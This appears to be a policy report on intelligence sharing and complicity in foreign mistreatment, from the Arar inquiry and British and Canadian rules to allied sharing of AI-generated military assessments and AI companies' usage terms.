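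Some witnesses dismissed these errors as minor. Investigators had also told O'Connor that they share even trivial details because nobody knows which ones will matter. He answered that if details are so important, they should be accurate.

Following RCMP policy would have prevented most of the errors. The policy required officers to screen information for relevance, reliability and personal data before sharing it, and to attach written caveats. After the attacks, senior officers agreed with American agencies to share information faster. The officers intended the policy to stay in force, but they passed the arrangement down by word of mouth, and the unit's managers came to believe that "caveats were down". In April 2002 the unit gave the Americans its entire investigative database on three compact discs, unscreened and without written caveats.

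O'Connor concluded that American officials very likely relied on Canadian information when they detained Arar and sent him to Syria. He could not be certain, or establish whether the watch-list request played any part, because the United States, Jordan and Syria all declined to give evidence. He found no evidence that any Canadian official took part or acquiesced in the American decisions. He also could not tell whether Canada could have secured Arar's release sooner.

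On these findings, Canada would probably not be complicit in the transfer under Article 16, because the RCMP's officers were careless but did not know that the United States sent prisoners abroad for interrogation under torture. Carelessness does not amount to complicity, but rules about what to check before a handover cover some careless handovers.

Such rules also have to ensure that departments share what they know. On 3 October, Arar told the Canadian consul that American officers had said they would send him to Syria. Two days later, an FBI agent told an RCMP corporal that the United States was looking to remove Arar, and asked whether Canada could charge him or refuse him entry. It did not occur to the corporal that the destination might be Syria, and neither department knew what the other had heard. O'Connor did not fault either department for this, but he wanted agencies to consult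 one another in future cases.

### Screening, caveats and originator control

O'Connor wanted the police to check information before sharing it, but not to share less. He wanted them to confirm that it had some connection to the recipient's investigation, that it was accurate and came from a source whose reliability they had graded, and that privacy law allowed its release. He also asked them to consider how a recipient might read their labels, since even "person of interest" can sound more serious abroad. For the flag on the traveller, this would mean asking how Service C's officers will interpret a score of 82.

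O'Connor recommended written caveats in every case. A caveat should name the institutions that may use the information, state what they may use it for, and give a contact for anyone who wants the terms changed. One of the RCMP's standard caveats allowed use by the "intelligence community" of the receiving government. O'Connor found this too vague, given that more than 20 bodies in Canada alone dealt with national security. He also wanted caveats to forbid use in any legal proceedings without consent. Older caveats had been aimed at criminal trials, but the Americans had removed Arar through an immigration procedure.

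These caveats rest on *originator control*, the rule that a recipient may not pass on shared information or use it for new purposes without the supplier's consent. Officials often call the restriction on further sharing the *third-party rule*. The RCMP unit broke this rule on 4 October 2002, when it answered an American request with material from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) without asking CSIS first.

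Company A's three caveats limit how long the flag lasts and what it can support, but they let Agency B forward it to anyone. Under originator control, Agency B would have had to ask Company A first. Company A would then have learned that Service C existed, and could have found out that Service C's officers detain people on a flag alone.

Courts will not normally enforce such a caveat. The system depends on trust and on each agency's fear that its partners will stop sending it intelligence. O'Connor thought that a written caveat makes a breach harder to explain away. He wanted Canada to protest formally to the foreign agency and its foreign minister whenever it learned of a breach, though an originator may never find out about one.

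O'Connor reasoned that a caveat would have required the Americans to ask before using the information against Arar, and he assumed that the RCMP would have refused. The unit's reply of 4 October gives some reason to doubt that a caveat would have saved him. In that reply, which was accurate and carried a caveat, the unit wrote that it could not link Arar to al-Qaeda. Three days later the US immigration service ordered his removal as a member of al-Qaeda. But the unit had not corrected its earlier documents or extended the caveat to them, so the Americans still had plenty of material suggesting a link.

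### The British procedure

Britain has turned similar concerns into a sequence of steps. *The Principles relating to the detention and interviewing of detainees overseas* (UK Government, 2019) bind the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and Ministry of Defence, the National Crime Agency, and the counter-terrorism command of London's Metropolitan Police. They cover, among other things, questions for prisoners in foreign custody and intelligence that staff know or believe will lead to someone's detention. Staff proceed as follows:

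1. If they know or believe that unlawful killing, torture or extraordinary rendition (moving a prisoner outside the law to a place where he risks torture) will result, they must stop and inform ministers. They should also try to dissuade the foreign authority, unless this would endanger the prisoner or themselves.
2. If there is only a real risk of one of these, or of cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, other rendition, or unacceptable standards of arrest and detention, they should not proceed unless one of two conditions holds. Either senior staff and lawyers conclude that the risk is not real after all, or reliable caveats or assurances, approved by senior staff, bring it below that level.
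3. If neither condition holds, they must consult ministers. Ministers need to know how likely the mistreatment is, what Britain's part in it would be, and what might happen if Britain does nothing.

Staff must keep written records throughout. To decide whether an assurance or caveat is reliable, they consider:

- how the partner gave or accepted it, for example in writing;
- whether its terms are clear and fit the situation;
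- how credible the person or body behind it is;
- whether anyone can verify that the partner keeps to it;
- how well the partner's earlier promises worked;
- whether the organisation has mistreated people in the past;
- whether Britain already has information that it broke similar terms.

Suppose that Agency B is the National Crime Agency, which is on the list, unlike an ordinary border force. Its officers know that Service C will detain the traveller because of the flag, and that Service C often holds people for months without a hearing. They do not expect torture, killing or rendition, so they need not stop at the first step, even if they are certain that the traveller will be held for months without a hearing. This would presumably count as an unacceptable standard of detention, so they move to the second step.

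Service C then promises to interview the traveller before detaining him. An interview might prevent a mistaken arrest, but even if the promise is clear, written and sincere, it doesn't address the risk that officers will still decide to hold him for months without a hearing. Agency B would do better to ask Service C to promise to bring him before a judge within a fixed time, and to let a consul or lawyer confirm it. If Service C refuses, the case goes to ministers.

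These steps all concern how the foreign authority will treat the traveller, and none involves checking whether the flag is correct. The police in Arar's case also failed to check what they were saying about him. Agency B would need a separate rule for checking the flag itself, similar to O'Connor's screening.

The procedure also depends on what staff believe about a particular person. If Agency B sends thousands of flags automatically and Service C detains only a few of the travellers, there may be no official who believes that any given flag will lead to detention. On a literal reading, the Principles might then not apply to any of the flags.

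Campaigners, including the legal charity Reprieve, have focused their criticism on the third step. When a real risk of torture, unlawful killing or extraordinary rendition remains after efforts to reduce it, the Principles set only a "presumption" against proceeding. A presumption can be rebutted, so a minister could in theory approve sharing intelligence despite a real risk of torture. For other kinds of mistreatment, including the traveller's, there is no presumption. The government responds in the Principles that consulting ministers does not imply that they will authorise anything, and that it lets them consider the full facts and the law in light of Britain's policy of never condoning torture. That is a fair description of what consultation is for, but ministers still have the discretion that the critics object to.

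An independent judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, audits how the agencies apply the Principles, and the agencies must report any failure to comply. An honest and reasonable assessment that proves wrong does not count as a failure. This is fair to officials, but it means many people could come to harm even if the agencies report few failures. The agencies must separately notify the Commissioner of possible mistreatment.

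### Two prisoners at Guantanamo Bay

The Principles are government policy. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, set out what English law itself requires in *Al-Hawsawi and Al-Nashiri v Security Service*, decided on 27 October 2025. The United States has held the two men for more than 20 years on suspicion of terrorism. They complained that British agencies had supplied questions for their interrogation, or received the answers, between 2002 and 2006. CIA records indicate that the agency's interrogators waterboarded Abd Al-Rahim Al-Nashiri during that time.

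The tribunal applied public law, the rules on whether officials have used their powers rationally and for proper purposes. It could not apply the European Convention on Human Rights, because neither man was ever within Britain's jurisdiction for the purposes of the Convention. It also could not decide whether anyone had committed a crime or owed damages.

It found that these rules impose three duties. An agency must take into account the risk that a foreign service will torture or otherwise ill-treat a detainee, because the risk is too obviously relevant to ignore. It must make reasonable enquiries of the foreign state and, if necessary, seek assurances. It must also refuse to take part if it knows, or ought reasonably to know, that the detainee is at risk.

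The words "ought reasonably to know" make the last duty stricter than Article 16, under which an official who never thought to ask is not complicit. The tribunal described press reports from the time, including the Washington Post's reporting by December 2002 that American interrogators at Bagram in Afghanistan deprived prisoners of sleep and kept them in painful positions. After that, an agency could hardly say it had no reason to ask questions. But the duty to enquire is less demanding than it sounds, because a court will intervene only if no reasonable agency could have thought the enquiries made were sufficient.

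Read literally, the duty to refuse leaves a minister who accepts that there is a real risk of torture very little room to go ahead. But in another passage, on cruel treatment short of torture, the judges wrote of a detainee "likely" to suffer it, which is a higher bar than a real risk. They were also judging events from long before 2019 and did not rule on the Principles, so it remains an open question whether a minister may go ahead despite a real risk of torture.

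The tribunal held that an agency may in principle receive information that another state obtained by torture, but may not encourage torture by supplying questions when it knows, or ought to know, that the interrogators are using it. This follows remarks by the House of Lords in 2005. The Law Lords barred courts from admitting evidence known to come from torture, but several thought ministers could still act on such information to find a bomb.

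By this test, the RCMP's worst decision may have come after Arar's transfer. In January 2003 it sent Syrian military intelligence a list of questions for Almalki, who was by then also in a Syrian prison. O'Connor thought the Syrians very likely took this to mean that the RCMP approved of his imprisonment and interrogation. The British Principles deal with the less obvious case of intelligence that arrives unrequested. If there is a real risk that it came from a mistreated prisoner, officials must consider whether continuing to accept it looks like encouragement.

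In an automated exchange, passing on intelligence could be hard to distinguish from asking questions. Suppose Service C sends back the results of its interrogations, and Agency B's software uses them to produce the next set of flags. Agency B has asked no questions, but if each new flag leads Service C to interrogate someone else, the flag has much the same effect as a question.

The agencies' lawyers denied that this line existed in law. They relied on the 2020 case in which the Supreme Court found no common-law rule against Britain sending evidence to the United States without a promise that the suspect would not face execution. The tribunal replied that the common law has condemned torture for centuries but has never condemned the death penalty. The suspect's mother had still won that appeal, because the transfer broke data protection law. Rules about personal data can therefore stop a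 handover even when a broader argument about rights fails.

The tribunal nevertheless rejected the two prisoners' complaints. It explained in public why the three intelligence agencies had the legal power to share intelligence with the United States, but gave its reasons for rejecting the claims about the three duties only in a secret judgment. Lawyers appointed to assist the tribunal had seen the secret material and argued for the men. The agencies admitted in public that they had been "too slow to appreciate" the risk to people in CIA detention, but would neither confirm nor deny the allegations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the agencies shared nothing about these two men, or shared something after making enquiries that the tribunal thought adequate.

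### Canada's Act and its reviewers

In Canada, officials cannot lawfully disclose or request information if doing so would create a substantial risk that someone will suffer torture or other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. They may proceed only if they can bring the risk below that level, for example with caveats or assurances. If they are unsure whether they can, the head of the department decides. These rules are in cabinet directions, which now cover twelve departments. The *Avoiding Complicity in Mistreatment by Foreign Entities Act* (Government of Canada, 2019) requires the cabinet to issue directions to the heads of the main security bodies, who must publish them and report on them every year.

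A substantial risk usually means that mistreatment is more likely than not, although a lower probability can be enough if the harm would be severe. The risk must also be to a particular person. This requirement suits a single report about a named suspect better than an automatic feed, where officials might judge each flag separately and clear all of them.

Because the ban is firm, much depends on how officials estimate the risk. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) compared six departments' ratings of the human rights risk in 19 countries in 2022. All the departments that had rated a given country agreed in only two cases. In three others, CSIS rated the risk as low while the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency, rated it as high. Some ratings were out of date, and departments measured different things or weighted them differently.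 NSIRA has repeatedly recommended a common set of ratings. Departments replied that their work was too varied for that, but NSIRA saw no reason why a department's mandate should change a country's level of risk.

The other six departments had no ratings of their own, but two used ratings from other bodies, the tax agency from CSIS and the immigration department from the RCMP. Both received only the overall level of risk, not the reasoning behind it. Service C likewise receives a score of 82 without an explanation.

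NSIRA also found that some departments in effect counted caveats and assurances twice. They used a partner's promises to lower its basic risk rating, and could then rely on further promises when they considered a particular case. They often gave these promises too much weight and did little to check whether partners kept them. Some treated a lack of bad reports about a foreign agency, or a good relationship with it, as evidence that sharing with it was safe. paNOW (2024) reported that, in an earlier review, NSIRA criticised a senior RCMP official for considering the importance of a strategic relationship when judging whether sharing information carried a risk of torture.

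For the fourth year running, no department had referred a case to its head. Across all departments, officials approved the vast majority of cases involving a substantial risk, after judging that they had reduced the risk enough. Some officials were more cautious. The foreign ministry dropped 64 per cent of the substantial-risk cases it formally considered, and the immigration department dropped 33 per cent. NSIRA suspected that officials were overestimating what a caveat can do. If so, some of the approvals may have broken the rules without anyone senior looking at them.

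The next review examined five disclosures in 2023 to foreign organisations engaged in armed conflict. NSIRA found that CSIS, the RCMP and the immigration department may not have complied with the directions, according to a Canadian Press story that CJME carried in July 2026. CSIS had attached caveats that limited use of the information to intelligence purposes, required the recipient to respect human rights law, including the Convention against Torture, and forbade sharing it further without permission. NSIRA called the caveats and accompanying assurances "inadequately designed" for the risks.

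Those caveats contain much of what O'Connor had recommended. They would probably have been an improvement in 2002, when most of the documents that the police sent about Arar carried no written caveat. But a general promise to obey the law is little evidence of how a particular prison or interrogator will behave. NSIRA wanted officials to plan how each measure would address the specific danger and to assess whether the recipient would respect it. NSIRA's *Review of Departmental Implementation of the Avoiding Complicity in Mistreatment* for 2023 records one case in which the defence department decided that it could not reduce the risk and did not share the information.

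Refusing to share intelligence also has drawbacks. NSIRA acknowledged that the law can create a dilemma when an agency wants to share information for humanitarian purposes with a country at war. It required five departments to study the problem, and they delivered their report in 2026.

### What Karlsruhe and Strasbourg require

In *Big Brother Watch*, a surveillance case, the European Court of Human Rights set rules on the secure storage and onward disclosure of intercepted material. It also required stronger safeguards when a state knows that the material it passes on is especially confidential, such as a journalist's.

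The German Federal Constitutional Court had already gone further in May 2020, in a case about the country's foreign intelligence service, the BND. It held that the German constitution protects foreigners abroad from the BND's surveillance of their communications. The two men at Guantanamo Bay had no comparable right in Britain. The court also treated each transfer of personal data as a new intrusion that needs its own justification. The BND may generally share such data with a foreign service only to protect especially important interests, and only if there are specific signs of a danger or a serious crime.

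The BND must also satisfy itself that the recipient will respect basic human rights and data protection standards. It may not share data if it has reason to fear that the recipient will use them for political persecution or inhuman treatment. It must base this judgment on realistic and current information and record it so that an independent body can review it. Intelligence services had used the third-party rule, a form of originator control, to keep partners' material from the people who supervise them, so the court required arrangements to prevent the rule from blocking independent oversight.

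The ruling's closest parallel to an AI feed is automatic sharing. The BND had searched intercepted communications for terms supplied by foreign partners, and could send back the matches without anyone analysing their content. The court allowed such cooperation in principle, but required the BND to check both the search terms and the matches for people in special need of protection, such as journalists and dissidents. The BND also had to obtain commitments from the partner about how it would handle the data. These duties apply to intercepted communications, so they would not automatically cover a risk score that Company A calculated from shipping records. If a court did extend them to such scores, Agency B would have to show how it had looked for the travellers Service C was most likely to persecute, even if no official had read the flags.

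## How do allied militaries share AI-generated assessments?

Britain's Principles and Canada's directions assume that an official decides whether to share a piece of intelligence with a partner. Armed forces now also exchange assessments through shared software, which can automate part of that decision. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to find and strike targets. NATO bought its own version in 2025. Palantir, which also makes ELITE, supplies both versions.

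### From a sensor to an ally

Maven is an AI decision support system. It gathers data from many sources, suggests what they mean, and helps people act on them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how the system is used to get from an image to a strike. In 2024 the system at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search satellite or drone footage and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. On one screen, a user can then select the target, compare the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result.

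In 2022, 20 people in one US Army corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets, or about one every minute and a half.

CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), disagrees, arguing that people under time pressure cannot easily verify what such systems recommend, and that the software has already narrowed their options before they see them. The comparison with 2003 doesn't settle the disagreement, because it concerns how many people the work takes, not how often the software misidentifies objects.

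An ally may see Maven's output on a shared system, or American officials may release it to the ally's own network. CSET's *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report by Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines four uses of this software among allies:

- *A common operating picture*, a shared map of where friendly and enemy forces are. Each enemy symbol on it is an assessment, and an ally who looks at the map may not know who or what put it there.
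- *Targeting*, where one country may find a target and another may strike it.
- *Foreign disclosure*, the process by which officials decide what another country may see.
- *Translation*. Language barriers have contributed to near-fatal incidents in past coalitions. But a translation can also change an assessment. If software renders "person of interest" as "suspect", it repeats one of the Canadian police's mistakes about Maher Arar.

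*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) warned that AI might make it harder for allies to work together. Six years later, CSET is more hopeful about the technology and finds that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic. Governments restrict what they share, their technical and security standards differ, and they don't fully trust each other or the software. Some are also less sure of American support and face a public backlash over buying from American firms.

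NATO has nevertheless moved quickly. Its Maven system received initial security accreditation in six months and full approval in a year, while accreditation on US networks can take 18 months. Security accreditation covers whether a system is safe to run on a classified network, but a Dutch or Polish officer would not learn from it how often a yellow box is wrong.

### When software applies the disclosure rules

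Coalition staff have tracked each country's caveats in what CSET calls "enormous spreadsheets". Someone who wants to use an allied image has to find the right row, read it correctly and remember it later. Software can apply the caveat instead if someone first writes it as a rule and attaches a matching tag to the image. When a user asks for the image, the software compares the tag with the user's country, clearance and task, and shows the image, hides it or refers the request to an official.

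NATO's Maven system can already restrict how shared information is used. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the AI chief of the NATO team that runs Maven, explains that if a country supplies an image as "not for targeting", his team can add a tag that keeps it out of the targeting part of the system. A similar tag could help enforce Canada's instruction that Washington must not use Canadian information for the boat strikes, provided that the Americans kept the information on a system that enforces such tags.

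The American system goes further. Its Machine-Assisted Disclosure feature tracks disclosure policy, processes requests, and automatically sends releasable products to partner networks, according to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed. It includes a policy library that runs on a large language model. Unlike a simple tag rule, which gives the same answer every time, a language model has to interpret the policy and may get it wrong. Such an error would matter more if the model effectively decides what is released than if it only helps an official find the right policy.

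Software that applies disclosure rules can release information it should have withheld, which may expose an informant or help a partner find and torture someone. It can also withhold information it should have released, and an allied patrol may then drive into an ambush that American analysts had already detected. Officials make both mistakes too, but a tired official may misjudge one report, while a badly written rule misjudges every report it covers until somebody notices. The rule is then easy to correct.

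Errors are especially likely when one piece of information is derived from another. If a model finds a launcher in the "not for targeting" image and puts its coordinates on the shared map without that tag, a targeting officer can use them and never open the image. Lubecke says NATO cryptographically binds restrictions to a data object as it moves between systems. That protects the image, but the restrictions are not bound to the new information an analyst creates by reading the coordinates aloud or typing them into a message.

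Some caveats are also much harder to turn into rules. Canada's intelligence service made some disclosures conditional on the receiving government's respect for human rights law. Software can detect whether a user is in a targeting workflow, but not whether the user's government meets that condition. The British Principles require a judgement about what a foreign service will do to a particular prisoner. If Agency B's software has a rule allowing Service C to receive smuggling flags, it will release the flag on the traveller however Service C treats the people it detains. Agency B could add a rule that sends any item naming a person to an official, but it would then lose much of the speed it bought the software for.

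### What the recipient needs to know about the model

An ally may be allowed to see an AI assessment but not know how to interpret it. Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, raised this problem at a conference in May 2026. He was speaking about intelligence from commercial companies, which NATO's 32 members share through exceptions and workarounds, according to *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026). Lynch called for new rules on data use, classification, contracts and release. He added that if AI has processed the data, allies must also ask whose model it was, what it was trained on, which assumptions were documented, what confidence threshold it used, and in what context.

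A recipient needs to know whose model produced an assessment, partly to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If three allies report a launcher in the same forest after running the same company's model on the same satellite image, a commander may take this as strong confirmation when it is really one report. The model's owner can also matter politically. Anthropic's Claude powered Maven's language features until a contract dispute led the Pentagon to order its vendors to remove Claude. An ally that had learned how far to trust those features would have to start again with another model.

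Training data matter because a model may do well in the conditions it was trained on and badly in others. A detector trained on vehicles in the Iraqi desert may struggle with vehicles under snow in Estonia. Company A's caveat about port records was about the same problem. Performance can also decline as conditions change. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which models degraded over time in 91 per cent of cases.

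A report that looks like a plain observation can contain hidden assumptions. For example, an analyst may have set up a model to treat every lorry at a known depot as military. The report "40 military lorries" then depends partly on a guess about who uses the depot. If the assumption were written down, an ally who knows that the depot has since become a food store could correct it.

The confidence threshold is the score above which the model reports a detection. Suppose an area contains 20 missile launchers and 2,000 ordinary lorries. With a low threshold, the model might mark 19 of the launchers but also 100 lorries, so only about one mark in six is a launcher. With a high threshold, it might mark 12 launchers and 4 lorries, so three marks in four are correct but eight launchers are missing from the map. An ally planning a strike would want the high threshold, while an ally deciding whether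 a road is safe for its convoy would want the low one. A threshold that one country chose for counting vehicles may therefore be dangerous for an ally choosing targets to bomb.

Lynch proposed that NATO's national and commercial partners use one common AI model and interface. This would make assessments easier to compare, and allies would need to learn the weaknesses of only one model. But those weaknesses would affect everybody at once, and an enemy who learned to fool the model could fool the whole alliance. Using different models can produce conflicting assessments, which are a nuisance but can alert an analyst to a mistake.

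Some allies would be unable to check a common model themselves. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has said that NATO and Five Eyes partners cannot match American resources, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026). *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, finds that European members have adopted military AI unevenly and argues that they need to be able to use it without the United States. SIGNAL Media's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) notes that France has tested its own command system, Arcadia, and that the Dutch parliament has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years. More national systems would give allies more control over the models they rely on, but allies would also have to explain the output of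 more models to each other.

### How senior officials read AI-enriched intelligence

Hughes and colleagues studied what happens when such assessments reach decision-makers. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, commissioned the work from a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers interviewed or held focus groups with 30 analysts and other officials. They then gave 16 senior officials an invented election-security scenario, with made-up results from a plausible AI classifier, and watched how they reached decisions.

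The officials examined the AI material much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable relying on models whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted confirmation from other sources. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They considered AI output a good reason to start an investigation, but not enough on its own for high-stakes action. The minority who asked for technical details led the discussion, and some of their colleagues couldn't keep up. One of these colleagues said afterwards, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

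An exercise with sixteen participants is limited evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have behaved differently because they knew they were being watched. The exercise took place in January 2024, and the researchers expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became familiar. They did not study operational or tactical decisions, so it is hard to tell from their results whether an officer using Maven is equally cautious.

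The researchers proposed a way to spare senior officials most of the technical detail. An analyst would start with measures such as a model's error rates and the origin of its training data, and reduce them to two ratings, one for accuracy and one for consistency over time. The analyst would then combine these into a single "statistical confidence" rating, which would help determine the wording of the final report. Most reports would need to say only that AI had been used. Officials who wanted more detail could ask for a technical annex.

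This is reasonable inside one government, where the analyst has the measurements and a minister can summon the analyst. It works less well across a border, because a foreign recipient may receive only the final wording, after the supplier has removed nearly everything Lynch wanted to know. The study left intelligence from allies for future research, but its method suggests that the annex should accompany any report sent abroad.

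The final wording can also mislead. British analysts use a fixed scale of phrases, the Probability Yardstick, on which "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) explains that analysts use words because numbers would make most judgements look too precise. But AI scores are numbers, and an analyst might be tempted to turn the traveller's 82 into "highly likely". If the 82 was only a rank among the travellers screened, the phrase would be false, and Service C would no longer have the number, which might have prompted someone to ask what it meant. British analysts also separately rate their confidence in the basis for a judgement as high, moderate or low, and they can use this rating to record such doubts.

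The researchers' first recommendation was that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts, should issue guidance on describing uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence and on when to disclose that AI was used. In the UK government's *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, published with the study in April 2024, the deputy prime minister promised to "carefully consider" the findings. In March 2025, the government published its guidance on uncertainty and the *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*. Neither document mentions AI. Under the standards, analysts should record the methods they use but may omit them from the report. Agencies may have internal guidance, but the recommendation has not been publicly fulfilled.

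*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 report by the London-based campaign group Privacy International, finds that Britain still exempts its intelligence agencies from many rules even when it regulates AI, and that they use AI with few guardrails. Because the agencies operate in secret, the group had to rely on leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. "Few guardrails" may be too strong, since Hughes and colleagues mention detailed internal policies on AI, and the Principles apply to intelligence about detainees whether or not AI helped to produce it. But Hughes and colleagues also found no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for AI systems across the British government. A partner that receives a British AI assessment therefore has to trust a process it probably cannot inspect.

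### Which state answers for a shared system

In *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the international lawyer Bérénice Boutin distinguishes three ways a state can become responsible. It can break the law by using an AI system. It can fail to ensure, while developing or acquiring a system, that the system complies with international law. It can also become responsible in connection with the conduct of another state or a private actor, as in complicity under Article 16.

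Suppose one state develops a detector and supplies it to an ally, whose officer orders an unlawful strike on a school bus that the software has labelled as a launcher. The ally is responsible for the strike because its armed forces carried it out, and it cannot shift that responsibility to the software. It may also have failed in its duties earlier if it bought the detector without testing it on the kinds of vehicles and in the weather it would encounter.

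Even if the supplying state is not complicit, its conduct during development may matter. A duty to ensure that a system complies with the law can cover carelessness, which Article 16 does not. It is less clear how far this duty extends to Maven. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but the United States is not a party, and lawyers can dispute whether software that only recommends targets falls into any of these categories.

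Responsibility is harder to divide when allies run a system together. One country's satellite may supply the image, another's analyst may confirm the label, and a third's pilot may drop the bomb. Each state is responsible for what its own people did, and more than one can be responsible for the same wrongful act. To apply these rules, a court would need to know who confirmed the label, what that person could see, and which caveats the software attached. A shared system could record all of this much more reliably than a spreadsheet, but the allies would have to agree to keep the records and let someone outside the alliance read them.

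## What do AI companies require of those who use their outputs?

AI companies put their conditions in contracts, whereas a state that attaches a caveat to intelligence can rely on little except the recipient's wish to keep receiving more. A business that builds on a company's model accepts commercial terms, which cover matters such as payment and liability, and a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses and the precautions required for riskier uses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly sell access to models that customers cannot copy. Meta has published the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of its Llama models, so anyone can download one and run it without Meta's involvement.

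### Whom the terms bind

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use its model Claude through a cloud provider, a reseller or another firm's software. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*.

Someone who only receives an output is outside the policy. Suppose a software firm uses Claude to rate loan applicants. If it emails the ratings to a lender, the firm is a user and the lender is not. If the lender's staff instead get the same ratings by typing the applications into the firm's tool, which passes them to Claude, the lender is a user too, even if nobody there has heard of Anthropic.

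OpenAI relies more on making its customers responsible for what other people do. Its *Business Terms*, which it has since replaced, made the customer responsible for everything its end users did through its application and "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". The 2025 version of the replacement, the Services Agreement, also makes the customer responsible for its end users' activities.

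### Credit, jobs, law and medicine

Anthropic requires two precautions when Claude makes a recommendation in any of eleven areas, including credit, employment, law, medicine and immigration status. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it or delivers it as advice. The reviewer remains responsible for its accuracy. The user must also make sure that the person affected knows AI was involved, but need not say which model.

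In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited these rules to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses, so they arguably would not have covered a rating that a software firm sells to a lender. The 2026 policy treats producing a creditworthiness assessment for a lending decision as a high-risk use, whoever buys it. The software firm cannot review the lender's decision, so it has to get the lender to do so, and Anthropic does not specify how.

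However, nobody needs to review a decision to pay an insurance claim or grant a public benefit if it is wholly favourable and the law allows it. Internal research or summarising that is not the final recommendation is also exempt. This second exemption could matter a good deal in a long chain. If the software firm sends the lender a summary of an applicant's bank statements, and the lender's own model then rejects him, the firm can argue that it supplied no recommendation. That argument would be harder to make if the summary described his spending as "reckless".

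OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, including credit, employment, law, medicine, policing and migration. OpenAI does not specify the reviewer's qualifications in this rule, and it has no general rule that customers must tell affected people about the AI. A separate rule requires a licensed professional to be involved when a tool gives other people tailored advice of a kind that needs a licence.

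Google's December 2024 prohibited use policy is similar to OpenAI's. It requires human supervision of automated decisions that seriously harm someone's rights in areas such as employment, finance and healthcare. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 has no general rule requiring review, but it forbids unlawful discrimination in credit and employment, and the unlicensed practice of law or medicine.

| Developer | Whom the rules bind | Human review of high-stakes decisions | Telling the affected person |
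|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anyone who submits inputs | Yes, by a qualified person who can change the result | Yes |
| OpenAI | Users of its services, with the customer answering for its end users | Yes | No general rule |
| Google | Users of its generative AI | Yes, if the decision seriously harms someone's rights | No general rule |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Anyone who uses or distributes the model | No general rule | No, but end users must learn of known dangers |

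Policing has stricter rules. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to make or suggest decisions to investigate, arrest or detain anyone, even if a qualified person reviews the output. If Company A had built its traveller screening on Claude, the flag would therefore break Anthropic's ordinary policy. But Anthropic can agree different restrictions with a government customer if it considers the safeguards adequate.

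Company A would need OpenAI's approval first, because OpenAI reviews all national security and law enforcement uses. Any exception it grants covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. This resembles originator control, since Company A would have to go back to OpenAI before offering the screening to a different border service. But OpenAI would rely on Company A to ask, and it would probably never find out if Agency B forwarded a single flag to Service C.

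### What travels down the chain

A *flow-down term* requires a customer to impose the same term on its own customers or users. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, require the customer to notify its users that factual statements in Claude's outputs may be false, incomplete or out of date, and that nobody should rely on them without checking. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* records three software contracts that repeat this warning and bind the software firm's customers to the current version of Anthropic's terms. Carahsoft, which resells software to the US government, includes the same warning in its own schedule.

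The warning is general, so it is much less useful than a caveat about a particular assessment. A lender that reads "outputs may be false" on every product will not learn that a rating is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country. The warning also reaches only those who use the software. Neither company requires its customers to pass conditions on to everyone who later receives a credit rating or a flag.

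Both companies write broader terms for outputs that someone might use to train a rival model. OpenAI forbids customers to use outputs for this purpose or to supply them to anyone else for it, even if the outputs come from ordinary use of a product. Its stated reason is that training on outputs can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards, which is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. The ban shows that a company can write a condition about what happens to an output after the first customer has finished with it, but it does not settle whether a court would enforce that condition against someone who is not a party to the contract.

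### Who pays for a wrong answer

Anthropic supplies outputs "as is", with no promise that they are accurate, and leaves customers to judge whether the outputs suit their purposes. It excludes liability for indirect losses such as lost profits, and limits its liability for other losses to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the software firm paid $50,000 a year and faulty ratings cost it $3 million, it could recover at most $50,000. The same limit applies to the customer's liability to Anthropic. OpenAI's older terms set a similar limit, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

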